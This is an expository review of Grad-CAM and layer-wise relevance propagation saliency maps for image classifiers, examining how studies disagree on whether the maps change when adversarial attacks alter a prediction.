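# When Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation miss a changed prediction

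## What Grad-CAM and relevance propagation compute, and what it means for a map to stay unchanged

Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Both produce a saliency map, a heatmap that scores how much each part of the image mattered to the network's output for one class. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence. For example, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) mentions researchers who applied LRP to brain scans to locate the evidence for Alzheimer's disease.

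That use assumes that the map changes when the network's prediction does. A small edit to an image can change the prediction, and several studies report that the map then stays almost the same, while others report that it changes. Jindong Gu and Volker Tresp examined the problem in LRP and in a comparison of clean and attacked images. To weigh the evidence, a reader needs to know what the two methods compute and what "unchanged" means in each comparison.

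### Classifiers, logits and saliency maps

An image enters the network as an array of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The network passes these numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes how a neuron multiplies the outputs of the neurons below it by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The networks discussed here are mostly convolutional, which means that many of their layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place.

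The final layer has one neuron for each class. Its output is the logit, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_k e^{y^k}}$$

where $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the logits are 5 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "car". Softmax gives about 72%, 27% and 1%, and the network predicts "dog". Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these percentages exactly as they were, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The prediction is a matter of ranking. Grad-CAM and LRP, however, each explain one logit at a time, and much of the later argument turns on the gap between explaining a score and explaining a ranking.

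Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, define a saliency map as a function of an image, a model and an output class. The output class chosen for the map is the explained class. It can differ from the class the network predicts, as when one draws the "cat" map of an image that the network labels "dog". A method is class-discriminative if changing the explained class changes its map of the same image. A map is faithful if it shows what the network's output depended on. A method can have either property without the other. For example, its maps may differ between classes but still highlight pixels that the output did not depend on.

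The simplest maps use the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes as one input value changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed such maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where a pixel scores highly if changing it slightly would change the logit a lot. Grad-CAM also uses the gradient, but with respect to the values in a layer deep inside the network.

### How Grad-CAM builds a map

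*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, which uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last. Feature maps at that depth respond to high-level content such as object parts and still roughly preserve location, which any later fully connected layers lose.

Grad-CAM begins by giving each feature map a weight. For the explained class $c$, it computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every entry of the feature map and takes the average:

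$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of the $k$-th feature map at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is positive if increasing the feature map's values would on average raise the logit, and negative if it would lower it. Each feature map gets a single weight, so averaging discards any variation in the gradient across positions.

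The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they want to keep only the places that support the explained class. They think negative positions probably belong to other classes in the image. The resulting grid is coarse: for VGG-16, a classifier often used in this literature, it is 14 by 14. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of about 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid values, and overlays the result on the photograph in colour.

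For a given image, the class being explained affects a Grad-CAM map only through the weights, because the feature maps are the same for every class. Suppose a layer has two feature maps, one with the value 4 at the top left, where a dog's head is, and one with the value 3 at the bottom right, where a cat sits, with zeros elsewhere. If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right, and removing negative values leaves only the dog's head. If the weights for "cat" are −0.1 and 0.6, the sums are −0.4 and 1.8, and the same step leaves only the cat.

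Some classifiers average each feature map to a single number and compute every logit as a weighted sum of those averages. In these networks, Grad-CAM's weights match the network's own final weights up to a constant factor, and the map, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, is a spatial breakdown of the logit apart from any bias. Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM as an extension of CAM, an older method that works only in these networks. In other networks, Grad-CAM's weights are a linear approximation to everything that happens after the chosen layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) accordingly classes CAM-family maps as enlarged attributions to an intermediate layer, whose pixel values do not in general add up to the output.

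### How LRP divides a logit

LRP makes that sum a requirement. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to split a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. They call the contribution of a neuron or a pixel its relevance. At the top of the network, the output neuron of the explained class holds its whole logit as relevance and the other output neurons hold none. LRP then moves the relevance down one layer at a time, and the total stays the same at every layer:

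$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

In this equation, called the conservation principle, $f(x)$ is the logit for image $x$, $R_j^{(l+1)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l+1$, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in the layer below, and the last sum runs over the pixels $p$.

A map can satisfy conservation and still be useless. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that spreading the logit evenly over all pixels, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, would satisfy the principle. The content of an LRP map comes from the rule that divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many such rules can meet, so a finding about one rule may not hold for another.

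The most natural rule divides relevance in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed on the way up, its activation (output value) times the connecting weight. This rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the shares then have a denominator close to zero. One repair adds a small constant, $\epsilon$, to the denominator. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by two factors, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the negative contributions drop out altogether, and for layers whose inputs are never negative the result is the z-plus rule:

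$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}^{+}\, x_i}{\sum_{h} w_{hj}^{+}\, x_h}, \qquad R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j s_{ij}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ if that weight is positive, and zero otherwise. The index $h$ in the denominator runs over all the neurons that feed neuron $j$, so the fraction $s_{ij}$ is the share of neuron $j$'s positive input that came from neuron $i$. Neuron $i$ receives that share of the relevance of every neuron $j$ above it, and the second equation sums these amounts.

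For a neuron with three inputs whose activations are 2, 1 and 3 and whose weights are 0.5, −1 and 1, the contributions are 1, −1 and 3, which add up to 3. If the neuron has a relevance of 3, the proportional rule assigns 1, −1 and 3 to the inputs. The z-plus rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the 3 in the ratio 1 to 3, which gives 0.75, 0 and 2.25. Both rules conserve the total, but the z-plus result doesn't show that the second input's contribution was negative.

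Montavon and colleagues derived the z-plus rule by approximating each neuron's relevance with a first-order Taylor expansion, which describes a function by its slope at a nearby reference point. The rule is still used, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) focuses on it because of the quality of its pictures. The pixels need a variant because their values can be negative after preprocessing. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) used a typical configuration in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applying the variant to the first convolutional layer and the z-plus rule to all later convolutional and fully connected layers. Where the network keeps only the largest value in a small region (max pooling), all the relevance goes to the neuron that supplied that value. The procedure skips biases and normalisation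 layers. It computes a value for every pixel, whereas Grad-CAM enlarges a coarser grid.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the best-known illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to many small changes adding up. A weighted sum over $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$, increases by $\epsilon m n$ if every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel is too small to see.

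Five kinds of attack come up repeatedly:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, moves every pixel once by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the network's error, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$, where $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size and clips the image after each step so that no pixel ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
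- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes the same kind of repeated, bounded step but starts from random points within the permitted range.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), treats the task as an optimisation problem and searches for a perturbation that is as small as possible, by a chosen measure of size, and still produces the wrong class.
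- An adversarial patch is a small, visible, optimised square that an attacker pastes on an image to force a chosen prediction.

The attacks differ in strength. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest perturbation, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that FGSM underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has become the standard benchmark. In their ordinary form, all five attacks are designed to change the prediction and have no term for the saliency map, so any effect on the map is a by-product. A dual attack optimises an edit to change the prediction and control the map at the same time.

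### Four outcomes of an edit

An edit to an image can change the prediction or leave it alone, and it can change the map or leave it alone.

| | Map nearly unchanged | Map clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction unchanged** | Stable map: what most users expect after a harmless edit | Fragile map: the better-known failure |
| **Prediction changed** | **Insensitive map: the failure in question here** | Responsive map: the map registers a change, correctly or not |

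Fragile maps, which change even though the network's answer doesn't, have drawn more attention than insensitive ones. Sarpong and Commey treat it as well documented that an attacker can produce almost any map while barely changing the prediction. A viewer who trusts such a map would think the answer had changed. An insensitive map stays the same when the answer changes, so a viewer who trusts it misses the change.

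A map can be insensitive to a changed prediction and still be faithful. Suppose an attack changes the predicted breed of a dog by altering how the network responds to the animal's head. A map that highlights the head before and after the attack may be right both times, because both scores depended on the head. If a map does change, it may highlight the wrong region. Judging whether a map is faithful therefore requires independent knowledge of what the output depended on. Researchers disagree on whether a map should change under attack.

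The two axes of the table also differ in that a prediction changes all at once, when one logit overtakes another, whereas a map changes by degrees. If "dog" leads "wolf" by 5.0 to 4.9, an edit that swaps those two values changes the prediction but moves each logit by only 0.1. A method that explains one logit then has little change to reflect, compared with an attack that drives the new class far ahead of the others. Comparisons are therefore easier to interpret when they include the scores as well as the labels.

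### The choice of explained class

After a successful attack, the explained class can be either the class the network originally predicted or the class it predicts now. Papers that use the same methods on similar images differ in which one they explain.

Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner", and then drew Grad-CAM maps for the original classes, "boxer" and "tiger cat". Holding the class fixed isolates the effect of the edit on the map. If the map for "boxer" doesn't change, the evidence for that class is still in the same place, as far as Grad-CAM can show. The comparison doesn't show where the "airliner" score came from, because it includes no map for that class. The tiny probability left for "boxer" also doesn't mean that its logit collapsed, since softmax reflects only how far "airliner"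 is ahead.

Gu and Tresp drew each map for the class that the network predicted on that image, so the explained class changed with the prediction. This is closer to what a user would see, since someone asking why the network predicted "airliner" would look at the "airliner" map. It also means that both the image and the class differ between the two maps. If the maps match, the method may produce nearly the same map for every class, or the network's evidence for both classes may be in the same place.

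Comparing the maps for the old and the new class on the same attacked image separates these causes. If those maps also match, the edit cannot explain the match, and the method has failed to discriminate between the two classes on that image. The same test of class-discriminativeness works on a clean image. Its result limits what a before-and-after comparison can reveal, because if a method returns the same map for every class, switching to the newly predicted class adds no information.

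### Measures of similarity between maps

Software usually normalises maps before anyone compares them, rescaling their values to a common range so that a colour scale can display them. Bach and colleagues, for example, divide a heatmap by its largest absolute value. This discards the map's overall strength, so a map with the values 2, 4 and 0 and a map with the values 1, 2 and 0 both become 0.5, 1 and 0. For LRP the loss is considerable, because conservation ties the sum of the map to the logit. Two maps that distribute logits of 20 and 2 in the same pattern look identical once normalised. Gu and Tresp point out that normalisation can hide real differences between the maps of two classes. Sixt and colleagues accept the loss as part of how people use the maps, so they treat maps that differ only in scale as the same.

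Dividing a map by its maximum can let one extreme pixel darken the rest, since the maximum is often a noisy outlier, as Gu and Tresp note. They instead divide by the sum of the values, separately for each colour channel.

After normalisation, researchers use several measures of similarity. The L1 distance is the simplest. It adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels, or averages them:

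$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} |a_p - b_p|$$

where $a_p$ and $b_p$ are the values of the two maps at pixel $p$ and $N$ is the number of pixels. Identical maps have a distance of zero. If both maps are dark over most of the image, the distance is small even when their bright areas lie in different places.

Intersection over union compares only the bright areas of two maps. After marking the pixels above a chosen threshold in each map, we divide the number of pixels marked in both maps by the number marked in at least one. The result runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical areas. It depends on the threshold and doesn't reflect differences in brightness within the marked area. Gu and Tresp use a related score for maps reduced to zeros and ones. Their score is the share of all pixels on which the two maps agree, including pixels that are dark in both.

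The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two maps window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average values of the two maps within the window, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are their variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical maps. SSIM is higher when the two maps get lighter and darker in the same places. Reversing one map's sign changes the score, and some LRP maps reverse sign when the network's last layer changes, so Sixt and colleagues also compare against the inverted map and keep the higher score.

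These measures can disagree about the same pair of maps. Suppose two maps of 100 pixels each have a bright spot of 5 pixels with the value 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the spots don't overlap. The average L1 distance is 0.10 and the maps agree on 90% of their pixels, which suggests they are nearly identical, but the intersection over union of the spots is 0. An author who reports that a map "barely changed" may be using any of these measures.

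No measure has a natural cut-off for "unchanged", so a score has to be compared with reference values. One is the similarity between maps of the same image before and after adding random noise of the same size as the attack, which indicates how much a map changes when the prediction does not. Another is the similarity between maps of unrelated images. Maps from one method can resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with the prediction, such as a shared tendency to be bright in the centre or along edges, so a score of 0.9 means little if unrelated images reach 0.85.

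## Maps compared before and after ordinary adversarial attacks

The most direct way to test a saliency map is to attack the classifier without trying to alter the map, then draw the map again and see whether it has changed. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps still highlighted the right objects, and considered this a strength. Gu and Tresp also saw little change across a range of methods, but considered it a failure. Later researchers measured changes ranging from almost nothing to a difference that a viewer would notice at once. Much of this variation seems to come from how the comparisons were designed.

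### Grad-CAM on a photograph classified as an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a dog and a cat. VGG-16 had given "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" a lower one. After the attack, it gave "airliner" more than 0.9999, "tiger cat" $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ and "boxer" $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" on the attacked image still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, and their abstract lists this among the method's strengths.

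These probabilities also say something about the logits, because softmax ties the ratio of two probabilities to the difference between two logits:

$$y^a - y^b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

By this formula, the "airliner" logit finished about 46 above the "boxer" logit and about 37 above the "tiger cat" logit. "Boxer" led "tiger cat" before the attack, but afterwards "tiger cat" led by about 8.7. At least one of those two logits must therefore have moved by more than 4, which is enough to change a class's odds against an unchanged rival by a factor of more than 50. The score behind at least one of the maps thus changed a great deal, but the map still highlighted the same animal.

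For the attacked photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues describe only which regions the maps highlighted, not how strong the maps were. Elsewhere in the same paper, they treated a map whose highest value fell below a threshold as a sign that the class was absent from the image. Once rescaled for display, a "boxer" map with a much lower peak would look the same as before.

The evidence is also thin, consisting of one photograph with no similarity score and no map for "airliner". The missing map is unfortunate because the paper does compare maps for the correct and predicted classes on images that VGG-16 misclassified without any attack. In those comparisons, seemingly unreasonable predictions often had reasonable explanations.

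### Gu and Tresp's comparison of clean and attacked images

Gu and Tresp start from other researchers' requirement that a small change to the input should leave the explanation roughly the same. They object that a small change can also make a network misclassify the image. The network then makes a "totally different" decision, and they see no reason to expect the same explanation for it. In their view, the strength of the network's response to an edit matters, not the size of the edit.

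They tested this on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that most of these studies use and whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They attacked a pretrained VGG-16 with FGSM, BIM and the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation. The maps for the predicted classes of the clean and attacked images were "visually the same" for every method except their own, an enhanced form of Guided Backpropagation, which is an older gradient method.

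Gu and Tresp argue that a map should reflect the network's strong reaction to the perturbation, although some might see it as an advantage that the methods "can still identify the object in the image even when attacked". If a method produces the same map for a correct answer and a wrong one, nobody can use it to find out what went wrong.

They also suggest a cause. Most methods explain a single logit, and earlier work had shown that the logits of different classes can be traced to the same pixels. An adversarial attack succeeds by changing the order of the logits. A method could therefore explain the old and new classes' scores correctly, highlight the same pixels for each, and still not show why the new class's score became higher than the old one's.

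The comparison is weak evidence about Grad-CAM or LRP in particular. It covers one network, and the maps were judged to be the same by eye. The claim is about "all the saliency methods" other than the paper's own and names none of them. The paper's introduction cites both Grad-CAM and LRP among the existing methods, but such a general claim can't replace a measurement of either.

The choice of classes is a further difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, the attack changed the prediction from vulture to kite, another bird of prey. The evidence for both classes presumably lies on the same bird, so two maps that cover the bird could both be right. Gu and Tresp would probably answer that the evidence shifted within the bird, since their own method highlighted the vulture's head before a successful attack and its wings afterwards. That may be so, but a viewer comparing coarse maps by eye could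 easily miss the shift. Changing the prediction to an unrelated class, such as a teapot, would have made a clearer test.

### Robustness or insensitivity

The two papers seem to contradict each other because Selvaraju and colleagues kept the explained class fixed, while Gu and Tresp explained whichever class the network predicted. The attack left the dog in the picture with no visible change, so a "boxer" map should still cover the dog. But a map identical to the old one is a poor explanation of why the network gave its new answer.

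Both observations could hold for the same method on the same image. If the "airliner" map of the attacked photograph also covered the two animals, Grad-CAM would pass the first test and fail the second, both because it highlights prominent objects whatever the class. If the map instead highlighted a patch of background, Grad-CAM would pass both tests, and Gu and Tresp's general claim would not hold for it. The published picture is compatible with either case.

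However, Gu and Tresp assume that when the prediction changes, the evidence for it must be in a different part of the image. That assumption is doubtful when the two classes look alike, as the vulture and the kite do.

### Little change when the yardstick is the object's outline

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, replaced the eye with two scores. They used 189 ImageNet photographs and a pretrained convolutional network, EfficientNetV2B0. They attacked it with FGSM and with ten steps of BIM, both limited to a change of 2.5%, and neither aimed at any particular wrong class. For each image they computed three kinds of map for the network's prediction:

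- Grad-CAM.
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image.
- LIME, which alters the image many times and fits a simple linear model to the results.

Accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under FGSM and to 45.50% under BIM, but the scores for the maps changed little. Grad-CAM's intersection over union (IoU) fell from 34.66% to 33.67% under FGSM and 32.75% under BIM, while SmoothGrad and LIME each lost less than half a percentage point. The root mean square error, which measures the typical difference per pixel, rose by about one point or less for every method.

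These figures are weaker support for insensitivity than they look, because the scores don't compare the clean map with the attacked one. Nur and Sadat instead reduced every map to its top 15% of pixels and compared it with an outline of the object, which they produced with a separate segmentation model and checked by hand. Two different maps can get the same score this way. If a dog covers 40 pixels of a 100-pixel image, a map that marks 15 pixels on the dog's head has an IoU of 15/40, or 0.375. A map that marks 15 pixels on its legs has the same score, although the two maps have no pixels in common. The study found that the maps stayed on the object about as well after the attack as before. This is close to what Selvaraju and colleagues had observed, except that Nur and Sadat's maps were for the predicted class.

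The averages also include images on which the attack failed. The accuracies correspond to 170 correct answers out of 189 before the attack, 111 after FGSM and 86 after BIM. More than half of the images in the FGSM average therefore kept their correct label, and there is no reason to expect their maps to change. Including them dilutes the average drop in Grad-CAM's score, but this is a minor problem and matters less than the choice of measure. If the whole drop under FGSM came from the 59 images that account for the lost accuracy, it would average about 3 percentage points on those images. The same calculation for BIM gives about 4 points.

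Nur and Sadat suggest that these scores, combined with these methods, may not be sensitive enough to reveal an attack, but they note that their sample is very small.

### One attack, two scores

In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash compared the maps directly and on far more images. They mainly studied a dual attack, but they also ran plain PGD as a baseline on 5,000 random images, a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. The attack changed no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Like Selvaraju and colleagues, they drew the Grad-CAM map for the original class both before and after the attack.

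Their first score is histogram intersection. They rescale each map so that its values add up to one and measure how much the two maps share. In its usual form the score is

$$H(a,b) = \sum_p \min(a_p, b_p)$$

where $a_p$ and $b_p$ are the values of the two rescaled maps at position $p$. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no common area score 0. After plain PGD the average was 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the map's total weight had moved to other places.

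The second score is localisation error, which is measured by checking a box around the brightest part of each map against a box that people had drawn around the object. The map's box was wrong for 66.68% of the clean images and 67.74% of the attacked ones, a difference of about 50 images in 5,000.

The attacked maps thus changed noticeably on one score and hardly at all on the other. Grad-CAM's map for the original class found the object about as often after the attack as before it, which extends the airliner example to thousands of images. This test was coarse, though, since two-thirds of the boxes were wrong even before the attack. The overlap of 0.77 shows that the maps can change without finding the object less often. It is hard to say how much of the lost overlap is due to the attack, because Subramanya and colleagues give no figure for random noise of the same size.

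### Clear change under strong attacks on a chosen class

The best evidence that maps do change comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. They too used plain PGD as a baseline for a dual attack. They sampled 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and pushed each towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded every time, and the networks assigned the wrong class a probability of about 1. The maps explained the network's current prediction, so the explained class changed when the prediction did.

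The main experiments used Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM. The two methods give nearly the same map for classifiers like the two used here, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169.

On ResNet-50, the average L1 distance between the clean and attacked CAM maps was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.10 for simple gradient maps. Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods that look for the region the prediction depends on. MASK solves an optimisation problem for each image, and RTS trains a second network to draw the map. The distance was 0.28 for MASK and 0.22 for RTS, and the bright areas of the clean and attacked maps had an IoU of only 0.21 for MASK and 0.29 for RTS. Zhang and colleagues write that a viewer can easily pick out the PGD images from the maps.

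These distances can be roughly judged against another experiment in the paper, in which Zhang and colleagues used their dual attack to make each method highlight a random patch of the image. The resulting maps had little to do with the clean ones, and the distance between them was 0.50 for CAM and 0.16 for gradient maps. Plain PGD moved the CAM map a little under half as far as this attack did, and the gradient map more than half as far. The figure for gradient maps is probably low because they are dark over most of the image, so it doesn't show that they are more stable.

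### Change that begins before the prediction does

Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, studied face recognition. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people, generated FGSM noise with one of them, ResNet50, and applied it to all five at increasing strengths. They then compared the Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked photographs by a score based on structural similarity:

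$$D = \frac{1 - \mathrm{SSIM}}{2}$$

Identical maps have a dissimilarity $D$ of 0. Over the five networks, $D$ averaged 0.127 at the weakest attack and 0.251 at the strongest, which correspond to SSIM values of about 0.75 and 0.50. The paper describes a consistent shift in the highlighted region and concludes that the networks fail because their focus moves.

The paper's own figures make that conclusion hard to accept. The table shows accuracy and map dissimilarity under the weakest attack ($\epsilon = 0.01$) and the strongest ($\epsilon = 0.1$), for images without extra preprocessing.

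| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Dissimilarity, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Dissimilarity, $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| InceptionNet v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% | 0.161 | 0.296 |
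| XceptionNet | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% | 0.162 | 0.280 |

At the weakest attack, accuracy barely changed, and for two networks it rose slightly, but the maps had already reached half of their eventual dissimilarity. Most of that early change must come from images whose predicted label stayed the same, so it reflects the maps' fragility rather than a changed prediction. VGG16 kept nearly all of its accuracy even at the strongest attack, so its maps provide almost no evidence about what happens when a prediction changes.

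The size of the shift also does not track how much the attack harmed each network. At the strongest attack, ResNet50 and InceptionNet v3 had almost the same dissimilarity, but ResNet50 still recognised about 71% of the faces and InceptionNet v3 only 25%. Someone who saw only the maps could not have told which network was harmed more. Chakraborty and colleagues do not state which class they explained, and their averages include every image, whether or not the attack fooled the network.

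In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues used random noise as a control to separate the effect of an attack from that of noise in general. From 1,000 ImageNet images, they obtained 93 adversarial examples that VGG-16 misclassified. For each, they also made a copy of the original image with Gaussian noise that had the same statistical properties as the adversarial perturbation. This noise usually did not change the prediction. They drew Grad-CAM maps at every convolutional layer, whereas most studies use only the last, and compared the maps by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall strength.

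The noisy images changed the Grad-CAM maps, but in most layers the maps of the adversarial examples differed more from the originals. This is good evidence that the attack caused at least part of the change. The deeper layers deviated more for both kinds of noise, and under attack the largest deviations were in the first convolutional layers of the network's fourth and fifth blocks.

Renkhoff and colleagues also count how often an attack "compromised" a layer, meaning that the similarity fell below the median for random noise. This count is harder to use because half of the noisy images fall below that median by definition. The reported rate of 40% at the standard attack strength is therefore no higher than noise alone would produce, which seems inconsistent with the lower medians they report. At twice the strength, the rate was 80%, well above the 50% expected from noise.

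### A stronger claim from a chest X-ray

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, make the most sweeping claim on this side, that an imperceptible change to the input "invalidates the entire explanation" from Grad-CAM or LIME. In the experiment behind this claim, they trained a network to find lung nodules in chest X-rays, drew the Grad-CAM map of one clean X-ray, and found that the noise from an attack on the same X-ray did not coincide with the highlighted region. They did not compare maps from before and after the attack.

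They reason that if the map showed what the network relied on, an attack should mainly alter that region. This premise is open to doubt because an attacker's noise goes wherever a small change in pixel values most affects the output, which may be a faint texture far from the nodule, whereas Grad-CAM marks where existing image features support the class. A network could therefore rely on the nodule and still be vulnerable elsewhere. The mismatch suggests that a Grad-CAM map is a poor guide to where a network can be attacked, but it doesn't show whether the map would have changed.

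Later in the same paper, Woods and colleagues remark that their Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "truck" on a small image of a cat were mostly the same. They had not attacked the image, and they had trained the network to resist attacks. For an image like that, switching the explained class from "cat" to "truck" would hardly change the map.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Set next to each other, the comparisons differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

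| Source | Method | Class explained after the attack | Attacked map compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Original | Position of the animals, by eye | Still on the animals |
| Gu and Tresp | Several | Predicted | Clean map, by eye | None visible |
| Nur and Sadat | Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, LIME | Predicted | Outline of the object | IoU down by 1.9 points at most |
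| Subramanya and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Original | Clean map | Overlap of 0.77 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CAM and three others | Predicted | Clean map | L1 distance of 0.22 for CAM |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Not stated | Clean map | Dissimilarity of 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Renkhoff and colleagues | Grad-CAM, every layer | Not stated | Clean map | More than under random noise in most layers |

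The choice of which class to explain can't account for the pattern alone, because studies that explained the predicted class reported both the smallest changes and some of the largest. Zhang and colleagues differ from the others in that group in the kind of attack they used. They targeted a random class, which among 1,000 classes is seldom closely related to the original, and drove its probability to about 1. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of its correct class, and the nearest alternative is often similar, as with the vulture and the kite. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes the perturbation, tends in its basic form to leave the new class barely ahead. Maps may therefore change clearly when a dissimilar class wins by a wide margin and hardly at all when a similar class wins narrowly. This is a conjecture, because none of these comparisons varied the target while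 keeping everything else fixed, and none reported maps for both the old and the new class on the same attacked images.

The choice of score affects the comparison nearly as much as the choice of attack. Subramanya and colleagues formed two different impressions of the same set of maps. In Nur and Sadat's results, SmoothGrad ranks last of the three methods by IoU but first by root mean square error. Neither the top-15% cut nor the histogram intersection would detect a map that became much weaker but stayed in the same place, because both discard a map's overall strength.

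Grad-CAM's coarse resolution can hide a shift in the network's evidence or exaggerate it. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 gives a 7 by 7 grid for an image of standard size, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The map may not change if the evidence moves from a bird's eye to its beak within one cell, but if the evidence crosses a cell boundary, about 2% of the map changes at once, and smoothing then spreads the change further. Shallower layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM separates classes much less well there. A researcher who picks a shallow layer may therefore see a stable map for reasons unrelated to the attack.

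Including failed attacks shifts the average change in the maps towards that of images whose label never changed. This makes maps from a stable method look less sensitive to a changed prediction than they are, but it can make maps from a fragile method look more sensitive. In the face recognition study, for example, changes in the maps for correctly classified images look like responses to an error.

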